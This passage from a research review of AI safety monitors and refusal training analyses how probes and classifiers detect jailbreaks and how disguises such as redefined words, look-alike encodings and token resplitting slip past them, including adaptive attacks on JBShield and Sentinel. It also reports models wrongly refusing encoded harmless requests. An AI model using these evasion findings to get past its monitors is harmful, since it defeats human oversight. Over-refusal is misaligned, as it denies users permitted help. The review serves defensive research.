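An ordinary question about mice scores 2 and triggers the alarm. A remapped question has the meaning without the word, and scores −1. If the old meaning of "letter" still interferes with the new one, so that the second number, for meaning, reaches only 0.6, the score drops to −2.2. Training on some remapped examples would make the two numbers vary separately and shift the weight to the meaning. Real hidden states don't divide so neatly into word and meaning, but a probe that reads thousands of numbers can fail in the same way.

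The layers a probe reads also affect what it can detect. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* found that the new meaning took over only in the middle to late layers, so a probe on an early layer would probably miss it, and one on a middle layer might catch it only partly. A probe on all layers can read the late ones, but it may not learn to use them if its training examples are plainly worded, since early layers may be enough to recognise harm in those.

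Averaging the probe's scores over tokens could then remove a signal that the probe did pick up. In the same study's logit lens readings of one remapped request, the replaced word appeared only at the substitute and the article before it. If one token scores 6 and the fifteen around it score −2, the 16-token average is −1.5. This example may overstate the danger, because nearby tokens could carry a general sense of harm even where the lens does not show the replaced word.

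None of the monitor studies discussed here tested words that the prompt itself had redefined, and a literature search found no other study that did. The closest evidence comes from disguises that share some features with this kind of redefinition. For example, Anthropic built its exchange classifier partly because some replies used harmless names for sensitive substances, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not report the probe's results on such replies separately.

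### Why independent errors matter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the most useful direct comparison of monitors that read internal activity and text filters, because it trained both on similar data and tested them on the same attacks at the same refusal rate.

The researchers first tested the exchange classifier, which judges prompt and reply together. Human testers sent 695,000 queries to a system with separate input and output classifiers and found 13 serious weaknesses. A weakness counted as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. With an exchange classifier, testers found two in 226,000 queries. The earlier rate would have produced only about four, so chance could explain the difference. The exchange classifier increased the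 cost of the safeguards by 50%.

The all-layer probe was meant to reduce that cost. It was trained on labels from a text classifier, using about a quarter of the available examples because more did not help. The researchers compared it with two exchange classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of that size. They tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges written by human testers whose work had not been used in training. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly as few as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

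Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the best result. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped much less. The researchers' explanation is that the probe was more likely than the smaller text classifier to catch attacks the Haiku classifier missed, because the probe's ranking of the attacks agreed less with the Haiku classifier's.

Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and an operator blocks a conversation when either one raises an alarm. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of the attacks that the first missed, so 10 get through. If they tend to miss the same attacks, 70 may get through.

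If a system blocks a chat when either of two monitors raises an alarm, their false alarms add up. Two monitors with independent false alarm rates of 0.1% would block nearly 0.2% of ordinary chats. Averaging their scores avoids much of this, because one monitor's correct score can outweigh the other's false alarm. With an alarm threshold of zero, a harmless chat that scores 1 on the probe and −3 on the text classifier averages −1 and passes. Averaging can also make up for a miss. An attack that scores 3 on the probe and −1 on the text classifier averages 1, so the system blocks it.

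The weights for the average came from the same data used to measure its success, which could inflate the result, but equal weights did almost as well. A bigger uncertainty is whether the probe and the classifier would make fairly independent errors on redefined words, as they did across 7,000 varied attacks. Both could miss redefined words if the training data contained few of them.

The hundredfold saving in computation comes from using the monitors in sequence. The probe scores every token, and the Haiku classifier scores only the exchanges that the probe flags. The system then averages the two scores. This arrangement let through fewer of the stored attacks than the Haiku classifier alone. However, it could miss remapped requests. If the probe gives one a low score, the Haiku classifier never receives it, even if it could have inferred from the story that the letters stood for mice. Setting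 a low threshold for passing exchanges to the classifier reduces this risk.

The final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had such a threshold. It was tested on a month of real traffic from December 2025, recording verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. But in the paper's side-by-side comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic and the exchange classifier 0.038%, so most of that improvement did not come from the probe.

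Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no attack that worked on all eight questions. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found about two weaknesses in that many attempts, a difference too small to establish that adding the probe made the system safer. However, the system appears to have provided similar protection with about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Testers had also failed to find a universal attack on an earlier version without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

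### Framing, depth and single neurons

A monitor can also look for signs of concealment instead of harm. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) separates a request's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the user presents it). For example, a question about what mice eat has the same goal whether the user asks it directly or as part of a play.

A small network was trained to turn a hidden state into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing. The training data were 6,269 prompts, most written by GPT-4.1, arranged in pairs that shared either a goal or a framing, but not both. Training made the goal lists similar for prompts with the same goal, did the same for framing, and penalised overlap between the two lists. It also required the two lists together to contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden state. The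 separation was only partial. In Llama-3-8B, differences in goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal list, but also 18% of the variation in the framing list.

The monitor compares the framing of a new prompt with that of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is more unusual than that of 95% of them. Its accuracy on eight models, with the layer chosen separately for each, was 74% to 94%, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier monitor of hidden states. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, which may favour the new method.

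Framing is a doubtful sign of harm when a prompt remaps words. A story that gives "letter" a new meaning is unusual whether or not that meaning is harmful. A children's word game and a disguised harmful request could have the same framing, so a monitor that relies on framing alone would flag both or neither. Such a monitor might refuse more remapped requests without increasing the harm gap.

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), tracks signs of harm across layers instead of dividing up one hidden state. To build their monitor, Sentinel, they trained a probe on the prompt's last token at every layer and recorded how each probe responded to different disguises. They then kept five to eight layers whose probes responded differently from one another and trained one classifier on those layers together.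 On Qwen3-4B, the early layers' probes detected requests that began with a fictional setting, while the last layers' probes mostly missed them. If a request's harmful meaning formed only in later layers, the early probes would miss it and the late ones could detect it, so reading several layers should help in either case.

Sentinel averaged 91% to 94% accuracy on four test sets across six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 58% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Without further training, Sentinel also reached 97% on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. One test set is fairly close to remapping. Its 200 prompts for image generators replace sensitive words with innocuous ones, and Sentinel scored 93% to 96% on them. But the prompts do not explain or demonstrate a new meaning for the replacements. The paper also describes the prompts as harmful,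 so the score is weak evidence about false alarms.

Sentinel seems to rely partly on surface cues, and a monitor that does so could easily miss "letter". Its training data were 1,000 sexual image descriptions and 1,000 harmless scenes at home, a very narrow sample of harmful and harmless text. The probes in Qwen3-4B already separated the two well at the first layer, where the model has done little to interpret words in context. On the most varied of the four test sets, Sentinel's accuracy was about 84% for every model, but it scored a harmful example above a harmless one in only 60% to 78% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy may therefore partly reflect an uneven mix of harmful and harmless examples.

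This problem comes partly from labelled examples of harm, which some detectors don't need. Each layer of a language model contains neurons. A neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to its response. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons as detectors in models with public weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and readings from the Jacobian lens.

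In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap reported that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Choosing neurons this way avoids fitting a detector to one set of harmful wording, but it does not guarantee that a neuron responds to meaning. A neuron that is active in passages about mice may respond to the animal or just to the word "mouse", and only text that mentions the animal without the word, or uses the word in another sense, can show which.

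### Attackers who know the monitor

All these results are less reassuring when an attacker adapts to the monitor. JBShield raises an alarm only if two signals, each read at a single layer, both exceed their thresholds. One measures harmful content, and the other measures features typical of a known family of jailbreaks. The original study reported that no adaptive attack succeeded against JBShield on Llama-3-8B.

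*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) retested the monitor against an attacker with full access to the model and the defence. JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both the harmful-content signal and the jailbreak signal. The attack therefore searched for additions to the prompt that weakened refusal and lowered only the harmful-content signal, while the jailbreak signal stayed high. In five configurations, 41% to 53% of the resulting prompts got past the monitor and drew a harmful reply. Recalibrating JBShield on more or fewer examples did not solve the problem. In a second mode, JBShield adjusts the hidden states when it detects either signal, but the attack still succeeded in up to 31% of cases at the standard calibration.

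Reading more layers makes such attacks harder. Liu and colleagues' attacks on a one-layer version of Sentinel always succeeded, after an average of 13 rounds of optimisation. Against the full monitor, the success rate levelled off at 58%. They suggest that changes that lowered the harm score in one layer often raised it in another. They call this kind of optimisation "effectively" infeasible, although the attack can work more than half the time. It failed when they also required the hidden states to stay close to those of the original refused request, but a real attacker has no reason to accept that restriction.

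*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) supports this with a theoretical argument that any defence that acts only when the hidden state at one layer leaves a region typical of harmless text will miss attacks that keep it inside that region. This follows almost directly from how such a defence works, and it does not show how easily an attacker can reach the region. The paper first appeared in June 2026 with experiments on seven models, but a notice in November withdrew support for all of those results because of errors in the evaluation code, leaving only the theoretical argument.

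*SteeringFrames* (2026) trained small alterations to the images accompanying requests to steer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without these alterations, the refusal direction scored harmful requests above harmless ones in 99% of random pairs. With an alteration designed to make the model comply, that fell to 55%, close to guessing. The attack did leave traces in the hidden states, but a defender has to know which traces to look for. Probes trained to detect a specific alteration fired on 91% to 100% of the prompts that contained it, with 5% false alarms.

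Derya and Sunar's repair for JBShield tries to avoid that need. It measures how closely the hidden states of the last five tokens match the refusal direction at three layers, which gives 15 numbers. It then compares these with the usual values for plain harmless requests and for plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt that fits neither group. The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)},$$

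where $f$ is the list of 15 numbers, $\mu$ is a group's average and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together within the group. With only one number, $d$ is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the two groups have averages of 0.3 and −0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at 0 is six standard deviations from both and stands out, even though it lies midway between them.

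At a 5% false alarm rate, the repaired monitor detected all 164 prompts built to defeat JBShield, and at 1% it detected 81% of them. A new attack made with full knowledge of the repair succeeded on 7% of prompts and required 13 times as much computation. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B, and their adaptive attacks only added text to a prompt. As they acknowledge, Bailey and colleagues had earlier bypassed related detectors by altering the model's input vectors directly, and nobody has tried that on the repaired monitor. Users of a commercial assistant normally can't alter its input vectors or inspect its hidden states, so these experiments involve a stronger attacker than most services face.

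The repaired monitor could catch a remapped request whose hidden states lie between those of plainly harmful and harmless requests, as they might if the old and new meanings of "letter" were both present. It would pass a request that resembled either group. Only the model's own refusal could then stop a request that looked plainly harmful, and one that looked harmless, as fluent disguises tend to, would face no further check. The repaired monitor detected 58% of prompts that another language model had rewritten to sound natural, while JBShield detected 77%.

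## Training experiments on unfamiliar wording and encodings

Safety training generalises to a new way of writing requests if the model refuses harmful requests written that way and still answers harmless ones. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about mice, then tests two versions of it with questions in mirror writing. Both versions refuse 95% of the questions about mice, but the first also refuses 95% of the questions about hamsters, while the second refuses only 10% of them. Only the second version applies the rule to mirror writing, but both would get the same score on a test with only questions about mice.

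The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones, is 0 for the first version and 0.85 for the second.

### When a high refusal rate means little

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm gap in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from a public test set and 100 harmless requests on matching themes. Each model received the requests in plain text and in an encoding that replaces some letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. The encoded prompts also included a statement that the text was encoded and a request to work with the encoding.

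| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harm gap, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, encoded | Harm gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

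All four models look safe under the encoding if only harmful requests are counted, and Mistral looks much safer than it does in plain text. Their refusal rates on those requests span only 8 percentage points, barely more than chance would produce among four identical models. The models differ more on harmless requests. Llama refused nearly everything, while Qwen kept most of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap between Mistral's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests shrank by so little that chance could explain the change.

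The models could decode most of the text, about equally well for harmful and harmless requests, so poor decoding doesn't explain the lost gaps. But the model that judged the replies also counted them as refusals if they merely repeated the request or were irrelevant. Two other models labelled a sample and put 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals in those categories. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the repetitions barely changed the gaps for this encoding, but irrelevant replies remained in the count. Some of Llama's "refusals" may therefore be failures to give any sensible answer.

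A different encoding, which uses bold letters from a set of mathematical symbols, produced different results. Llama's harm gap was 0.18, and Qwen's was 0.77, nearly as large as in plain text. Mistral could not read the bold letters. How much the gap shrinks therefore depends on both the model and the encoding.

Tülu's results also show that nearly equal harm gaps can come from different failures. In one run, Tülu refused 93% of harmful and 51% of harmless requests written with look-alike letters, a gap of 0.42. With bold letters, it refused 44% and 6%, a gap of 0.38. The model refused too many harmless requests in the first case and failed to refuse more than half of the harmful ones in the second. A report on a model's safety should therefore give both refusal rates along with the gap.

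Zhang and colleagues checked eleven earlier papers on attacks that transform a prompt and two benchmarks of wrongful refusal. Only one of the thirteen had encoded harmless requests and reported how often they were wrongly flagged. *Jailbroken* (2023) tried a single harmless prompt with each attack and noted that a model sometimes refused it.

### The effect of announcing a code

The encoded prompts differed from the plain ones in both their letters and the template that announced the encoding. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues also put the template around unaltered text, which gave the following harm gaps:

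| Model | Plain text | Template, ordinary letters | Template, altered letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

In Llama, the template alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, even though the text was readable. In Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the altered letters caused the loss. When the letters were ordinary, the announcement of an encoding was false, which may have made those prompts look more suspicious than prompts that really were encoded.

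Tests of remapping face the same problem, because a prompt can state a new meaning outright or convey it through examples. A model that tends to refuse whenever a prompt announces a code might refuse a request after "letter means mouse" without having decoded it. To detect this, a test could explicitly redefine some other word and then ask the question in ordinary language.

### What further training repaired

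Tülu 3's developers published its training recipe and released a version of the model from the end of each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All three versions start from the same pretrained model, so Zhang and colleagues could track the harm gap through training.

| After this stage | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, encoded | Shortfall | Harmless refused, encoded |
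|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 79% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 48% |

The encoded gap rose by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38). The recipe includes harmless examples meant to reduce wrong refusals, and their benefit seems to have extended to encoded requests. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement, since the refusal rate on those fell from 99% to 94%.

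Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the plain gap rose by almost as much as the encoded gap, so the shortfall did not shrink. This conclusion depends on subtracting one gap from the other. As a share of the plain gap, the encoded gap grew from 36% to 58%, which looks like a partial repair. By either measure, the finished model was much worse at separating harmful from harmless requests when they were encoded than when they were plain.

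The researchers also tested whether the encoding removes the model's internal representation of harm or only stops the model from using it. They trained a probe on hidden states from plain requests and applied it to the encoded versions. The probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the models still represented the harm.

Zhang and colleagues later withdrew this result because the probe had been trained on plain versions of the same requests it was tested on. If a model can decode a request, the encoded and plain versions produce similar hidden states, so the probe could succeed by recognising individual requests. On encoded requests it had not seen in either form, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one in 62% to 81% of random pairs, which was worse than on unseen plain requests. The signal may have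 weakened, but the researchers do not claim to know, and the experiment did not test whether the models use the signal.

The behavioural results also need replication, because the researchers chose their settings using the same 200 requests on which they report results. Larger models may behave differently.

### The same text in different tokens

Look-alike letters change a prompt's characters, but its tokens can change even when the characters stay the same. A model's software normally splits text in one fixed way, and the model trains on that split. If "mouse" is normally a single token, the vocabulary may also allow "mo" followed by "use". Someone who controls the tokens directly, such as a user of a downloaded model, can feed in this unusual split. A text filter that reads the characters would not detect the change.

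Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, first measured the effect of splitting tokens in harmless sentences. In the pretrained OLMo-2-7B, splitting one token usually changed little, and 39% of splits made the expected continuation more probable. But splitting "river" in a sentence about a river carving a canyon made the expected continuation about 56 times less probable.

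The safety-trained version gave no harmful replies to 200 harmful requests when they were split into the normal tokens. An automated search for splits that weaken refusal produced harmful replies to 40% of the requests. Random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens led to harmful replies in about 23% of attempts, so much of the weakness appears without any search.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained one probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and another to identify the topic of a harmful request. Both probes used the model's activations at the last token before the reply.

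| Tokens of the harmful request | Classified as harmful | Topic identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 76% |
| Random splits, as many as in the attack | 60% | 57% |
| Splits found by the attack | 32% | 59% |

Splitting the text made the topic harder to read. The search did not make it any harder, but it did weaken the signal the other probe relied on. The model could therefore still represent much of what a request was about while losing the signal that normally accompanies refusal.

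The paper calls its probe a refusal probe because it reads a token where earlier work found a signal of refusal rather than harmfulness. But the probe was trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, it may pick up either property. Its failure under attack therefore doesn't show whether the model stopped recognising the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse.

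Clearer evidence about refusal came from adding a refusal direction to the model's hidden states on 80 attacked requests that it had answered harmfully. The model then refused 79% of them, and harmful replies fell to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same size left harmful replies at 92.5%. The model's refusal mechanism still worked, but the attacked prompts had not triggered it. Earlier experiments found that adding a refusal direction can also make models refuse harmless requests, so this result helps explain the cause but does not offer a practical remedy.

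### Training for consistent behaviour

Wolf and colleagues trained a model to behave the same way however its prompt is split into tokens, using its original behaviour as the standard. A frozen copy of the original model receives the prompt with normal tokens and generates a reply. The model in training receives the same prompt with unusual tokens, followed by the same reply. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, summed over the reply. The model in training thus learns to refuse or answer each request as the frozen copy does, even when the tokens are unusual, and nobody has to label which requests are harmful.

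Another version matches hidden states instead of predictions. It reduces $\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2 / \lVert h_0 \rVert^2$, averaged over the layers, where $h$ is the trained model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and $h_0$ is the frozen copy's.

Only the prompt is split into unusual tokens. Wolf and colleagues prove that this does not change the best possible predictions, because the prompt is still the same text. If the replies had unusual tokens too, the model would learn to write them. In one experiment where they did, 92% of the model's output tokens departed from the normal split.

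The researchers trained OLMo-2-7B on a mixture of 28% harmful and 72% harmless prompts and ran a fresh search for damaging splits against each trained model. They measured wrong refusals with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Training | Successful attacks | Attacked requests the probe classified as harmful | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 32% | 6.5% |
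| Matching predictions, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 33% | – |
| Matching predictions, mixed prompts | 2.0% | 92% | 6.8% |
| Matching hidden states, mixed prompts | 3.8% | 98% | 6.4% |

The researchers trained the probe on the original model and did not adjust it afterwards, so mixed training largely preserved the signal in its original form. Attacks still succeeded 32.5% of the time when the same kind of training used no unusual splits, so matching the model's behaviour on normal tokens was not enough by itself.

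Training on harmless prompts worked poorly, which is probably the most important result for other kinds of unfamiliar wording. It removed about three quarters of the last-layer distance between the hidden states of normal and resplit harmful requests, but the probe did no better and attacks succeeded almost as often. A plausible reason is that the distance adds up differences in thousands of directions, while refusal depends on only a few, which training on harmless prompts does little to restore. The model trained only on harmful prompts refused more than a third of ordinary harmless instructions.

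Variety in meaning also mattered, and repeating a few requests in many forms did not make up for having fewer different requests. In Llama-3.2-3B, training to match predictions reduced successful attacks to 2.2% with the full set of prompts, 6.0% with an eighth of the prompts, and 20.6% with an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many splits of each. The results of matching hidden states depended much less on the number of prompts.

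The protection extended to spelling errors, which the training had not included. Eight random character changes raised the original OLMo model's harmful replies from 0% to 19.5%, while the models trained on mixed prompts stayed at or below 1%. The model trained only on harmless prompts did worse than the original, at 26.5%. The models trained on mixed prompts refused misspelled harmless instructions no more often than before, although refusals of misspelled XSTest requests rose by 6.4 percentage points with the prediction-matching method.

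The training had mixed effects on attacks that append a machine-optimised ending to the prompt. Matching predictions made OLMo and a Gemma model more vulnerable to one such attack but made Llama less vulnerable. Matching hidden states at the end of the prompt helped all three, but it lowered the accuracy of the two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, on general tests more than the other consistency methods did. Results also varied across models for another attack, which edits characters in the prompt. Training against one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore help with a closely related kind, such as misspelling, but have little effect on a more distant kind or even make the model more vulnerable to it.

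The exact success rates are uncertain because a model judged the replies. In a sample from an earlier version of the experiments, a single annotator agreed that 39 of the 56 replies the judge flagged were harmful. Another judge gave lower rates for every model, but each trained model still did better than the original.

### Training across contexts

Other remedies target changes in wording and framing. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) group prompts that share the same intent. Some have answers that a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions about whether a request is safe. Others disguise the request with a role play or another frame and call for open-ended replies. Another model has to score these replies, and it can make mistakes.

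A simple way to encourage consistency is to penalise the squared difference between the scores on checked and open prompts. But if the model scores 0.9 on the checked prompts and 0.5 on the open ones, it can remove the penalty by getting worse at the checked prompts. The researchers' method treats the checked score as a fixed target, so the penalty acts only on the open prompts:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{\text{open prompts}} \bigl(S_{\text{open}} - S_{\text{checked}}\bigr)^2 .$$

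The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B and tested it on prompts that other models had written by a different procedure. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model handled every version of a request safely in 13.7% of groups. The fixed-target penalty raised this to 60.8%, while the simple penalty lowered it to 8.8%. The fixed-target penalty also raised accuracy on individual prompts from 73.0% to 88.2%. The group score rose more because one failure makes the whole group count as failed.

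An experiment with a deliberately bad scorer shows why the checked prompts help. The scorer rewarded open-ended replies just for containing certain phrases, such as an apology. The ordinarily trained model learned to score well but did not become safe, according to a stricter judge. The model trained with the fixed-target penalty also scored well but behaved much more safely.

However, the safety experiments include no matched harmless requests, so they give no harm gap. A model that had become more likely to refuse role play in general could also score well. The researchers also found that training brought the hidden states for different versions of a request closer together, and took this as a sign that the model had learned the underlying intent. Wolf and colleagues' experiment with harmless prompts showed that hidden states can move much closer together without restoring refusal, which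 is a reason to be cautious about that interpretation.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

A model that reasons before it replies could restate a disguised request in plain terms and then judge it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, was an early attempt at this that trained models to consider written safety rules before answering. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, training a model to reason about safety lost nearly all its advantage over simple imitation on disguised requests further from the training data.

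Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, blame reasoning that is too brief for the complexity of the disguise. They found that Qwen3-1.7B devoted a larger share of its reasoning to safety when it refused than when it complied, and that this share fell as disguises became more complex. The correlation is weak evidence that more safety reasoning causes refusals, because a model that is already going to refuse needs less planning for an answer, which would by itself raise the share.

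They support the idea with a simplified theorem that treats a prompt as an equal mixture of one harmful concept and $k$ harmless ones, so the harmful concept makes up $1/(k+1)$ of the prompt. Under the theorem's assumptions, the number of reasoning steps about safety must grow at least in proportion to $k$ for the model to refuse. Real disguised prompts may not have this structure.

RAPO first trains a model to begin its reasoning with a paragraph about safety. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for matching the depth of this analysis to the complexity of the request. A separate reward favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection, harmful replies from Qwen3-8B fell from 62.3% to 7.4%. But the training prompts came from the same project as that collection, so this is not a strong test of generalisation. SorryBench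 is better evidence because it comes from a different source, and harmful replies to its disguised requests fell from 16.6% to 2.7%.

RAPO also made Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless requests, with compliance on XSTest falling from 99.2% to 90.4%. Attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts based on the model's replies still succeeded against the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 17% to 19% of requests. An older method that trains models to infer the user's intent did slightly better than RAPO against one of these attacks.

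As with consistency training, including harmful examples helped. Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful replies to 70.9% of the WildJailbreak requests before training, 37.2% after RAPO training on harmless data alone, and 15.8% after training on both harmless and harmful data. Harmless data helped more here than in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, possibly because RAPO makes the model write a safety analysis even for harmless requests, so it can practise looking for harm on prompts that contain none.

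### Practice on trick questions

A different approach teaches models, without mentioning safety, to look past misleading wording. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on 72,000 trick questions derived from posts on a Chinese forum. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there.

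During training, a frozen copy of the model receives each question with a note that explains the trick. The model in training answers without the note and learns to match the copy's predictions for that answer. Only about 1% of the questions concerned safety. The researchers tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of disguised requests, which gave nine comparisons. Training on trick questions alone reduced unsafe or questionable replies in eight of the nine, and the average reduction across all nine was 9.2 percentage points.

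The researchers then gave each model ordinary safety training, with 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless but sensitive ones. Models that had practised on trick questions beforehand did better in all nine comparisons, by an average of 12 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, unsafe or questionable replies fell to 41% with this practice and 65% without it. This time the safety training included no disguised requests, so the benefit did carry over to a new form. But the models that had practised also refused slightly more XSTest requests, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points.

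The gain was smaller when the safety training was already stronger. SInternal, another method from 2026, trains a model on worked examples of safety verification and then uses reinforcement learning. Adding trick questions before this training reduced the average rate of unsafe or questionable replies from 17.4% to 15.1%, but results were worse in two of the nine comparisons.

The researchers' analysis of the models' written reasoning suggests that practice on trick questions helped models apply safety rules, rather than helping them work out what a disguised request is really asking, as intended. After safety training, models with and without this practice identified the real task about equally often. But with the practice, a safety rule governed the reply before any harmful planning in about 15 percentage points more cases. The gap between identifying the task and applying a safety rule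 resembles the failure in which a model recognises harm but does not refuse, which Chua and colleagues tried to address by tying the signals for harm and refusal together.

The researchers did not train the models the same way on ordinary questions for comparison, so part of the gain may come from the training method instead of the tricks. They also ran each training only once.

Their theoretical model gives a useful way to think about transfer. It separates what a request means from how it is presented, and it limits how far a new disguise can move the model's hidden state:

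$$\text{average shift} \le \rho\,(A\cos\alpha + L\sin\alpha).$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the change in presentation, and $\alpha$ is the angle between that change and the kinds of variation covered in training. $A$ shrinks as training succeeds, while $L$ measures the model's sensitivity to changes that training did not cover. Training covers a new disguise completely when $\alpha$ is zero, but even successful training guarantees nothing about it when $\alpha$ is 90 degrees. The researchers did not measure these quantities in real models, so the formula cannot be used to predict which disguises training will cover.

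### How the remedies compare

The table gives one held-out result for each remedy. The tests differ too much for the rates to show which remedy is best.

| Remedy | Held-out test | Result without the remedy | Result with it | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching predictions, OLMo-2-7B | New harmful requests in unusual tokens | 40.0% harmful replies | 2.0% | 6.5% → 6.8% |
| Fixed-target penalty, Qwen2.5-14B | Prompts built by another procedure | 13.7% of groups handled safely | 60.8% | Not tested |
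| RAPO, Qwen3-8B | Disguised requests from SorryBench | 16.6% harmful replies | 2.7% | 0.8% → 9.6% |
| Trick questions before safety training, Qwen3-8B | Disguised requests from WildJailbreak | 65% unsafe or questionable replies | 41% | 6% → 8% |

XSTest requests are plainly worded, so the last column does not show whether a model would answer a harmless request in the disguise under test. Wolf and colleagues' check on misspelled harmless requests comes closest to testing this. The other remedies might have reduced harmful replies partly by making models more likely to refuse unusual prompts, as Llama was when a template mentioned an encoding.

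### New encodings and new definitions

An encoding changes how a word looks but not what it means. Once the model has decoded the word "mouse", whatever it learned about that word in safety training may apply again. Text split into unusual tokens is even easier to recover, because the characters do not change. A new definition gives an ordinary word a different meaning. When "letter" stands for mouse, the spelling and tokens are normal, and only the prompt links the word to mice.

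That link also depends on the sentence more than a cipher does. Goworek and Dubossarsky found that their redefinitions did not cause the same switch in completions where the new meaning made no sense. A model has to apply the definition only where it fits, while the old meaning of "letter" still competes with the new one, rather than replace every "letter" with "mouse" as it would when decoding a cipher.

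The results on encodings therefore mainly offer methods and warnings for work on definitions. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that a test of definitions needs harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones. Their withdrawn probe result is also a reason for caution when training a probe on plain requests and testing it on remapped versions of the same requests. Because harmless prompts did so little to restore refusal in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, training on harmless redefinitions alone may teach a model to follow new meanings without teaching it to refuse when those meanings are harmful.

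Consistency training could be adapted to redefined words. The frozen copy would receive "What do mice eat?", and the model in training would receive a definition followed by "What do letters eat?" But the proof that resplitting leaves the best predictions unchanged would no longer apply, because the two prompts are different texts. A user who has renamed mice may reasonably expect an answer that calls them "letters", so training the model to give an identical reply could teach it to ignore harmless definitions.

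None of these studies trains a model on some definitions and tests its refusals on others. A literature search found no safety study that does, although the search was too brief to establish that none exists. Such a study would have to vary the substitute word and its meaning separately. Suppose a developer forbids a model to discuss mice or rats and trains it to refuse when "letter" means mouse. Four tests would then show how far the training carries over:

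| Definition in the test | What differs from training |
|---|---|
| "Letter" means mouse, in new sentences | Only the surrounding text |
| "Lamp" means mouse | The substitute word |
| "Letter" means rat | The meaning |
| "Lamp" means rat | The substitute word and the meaning |

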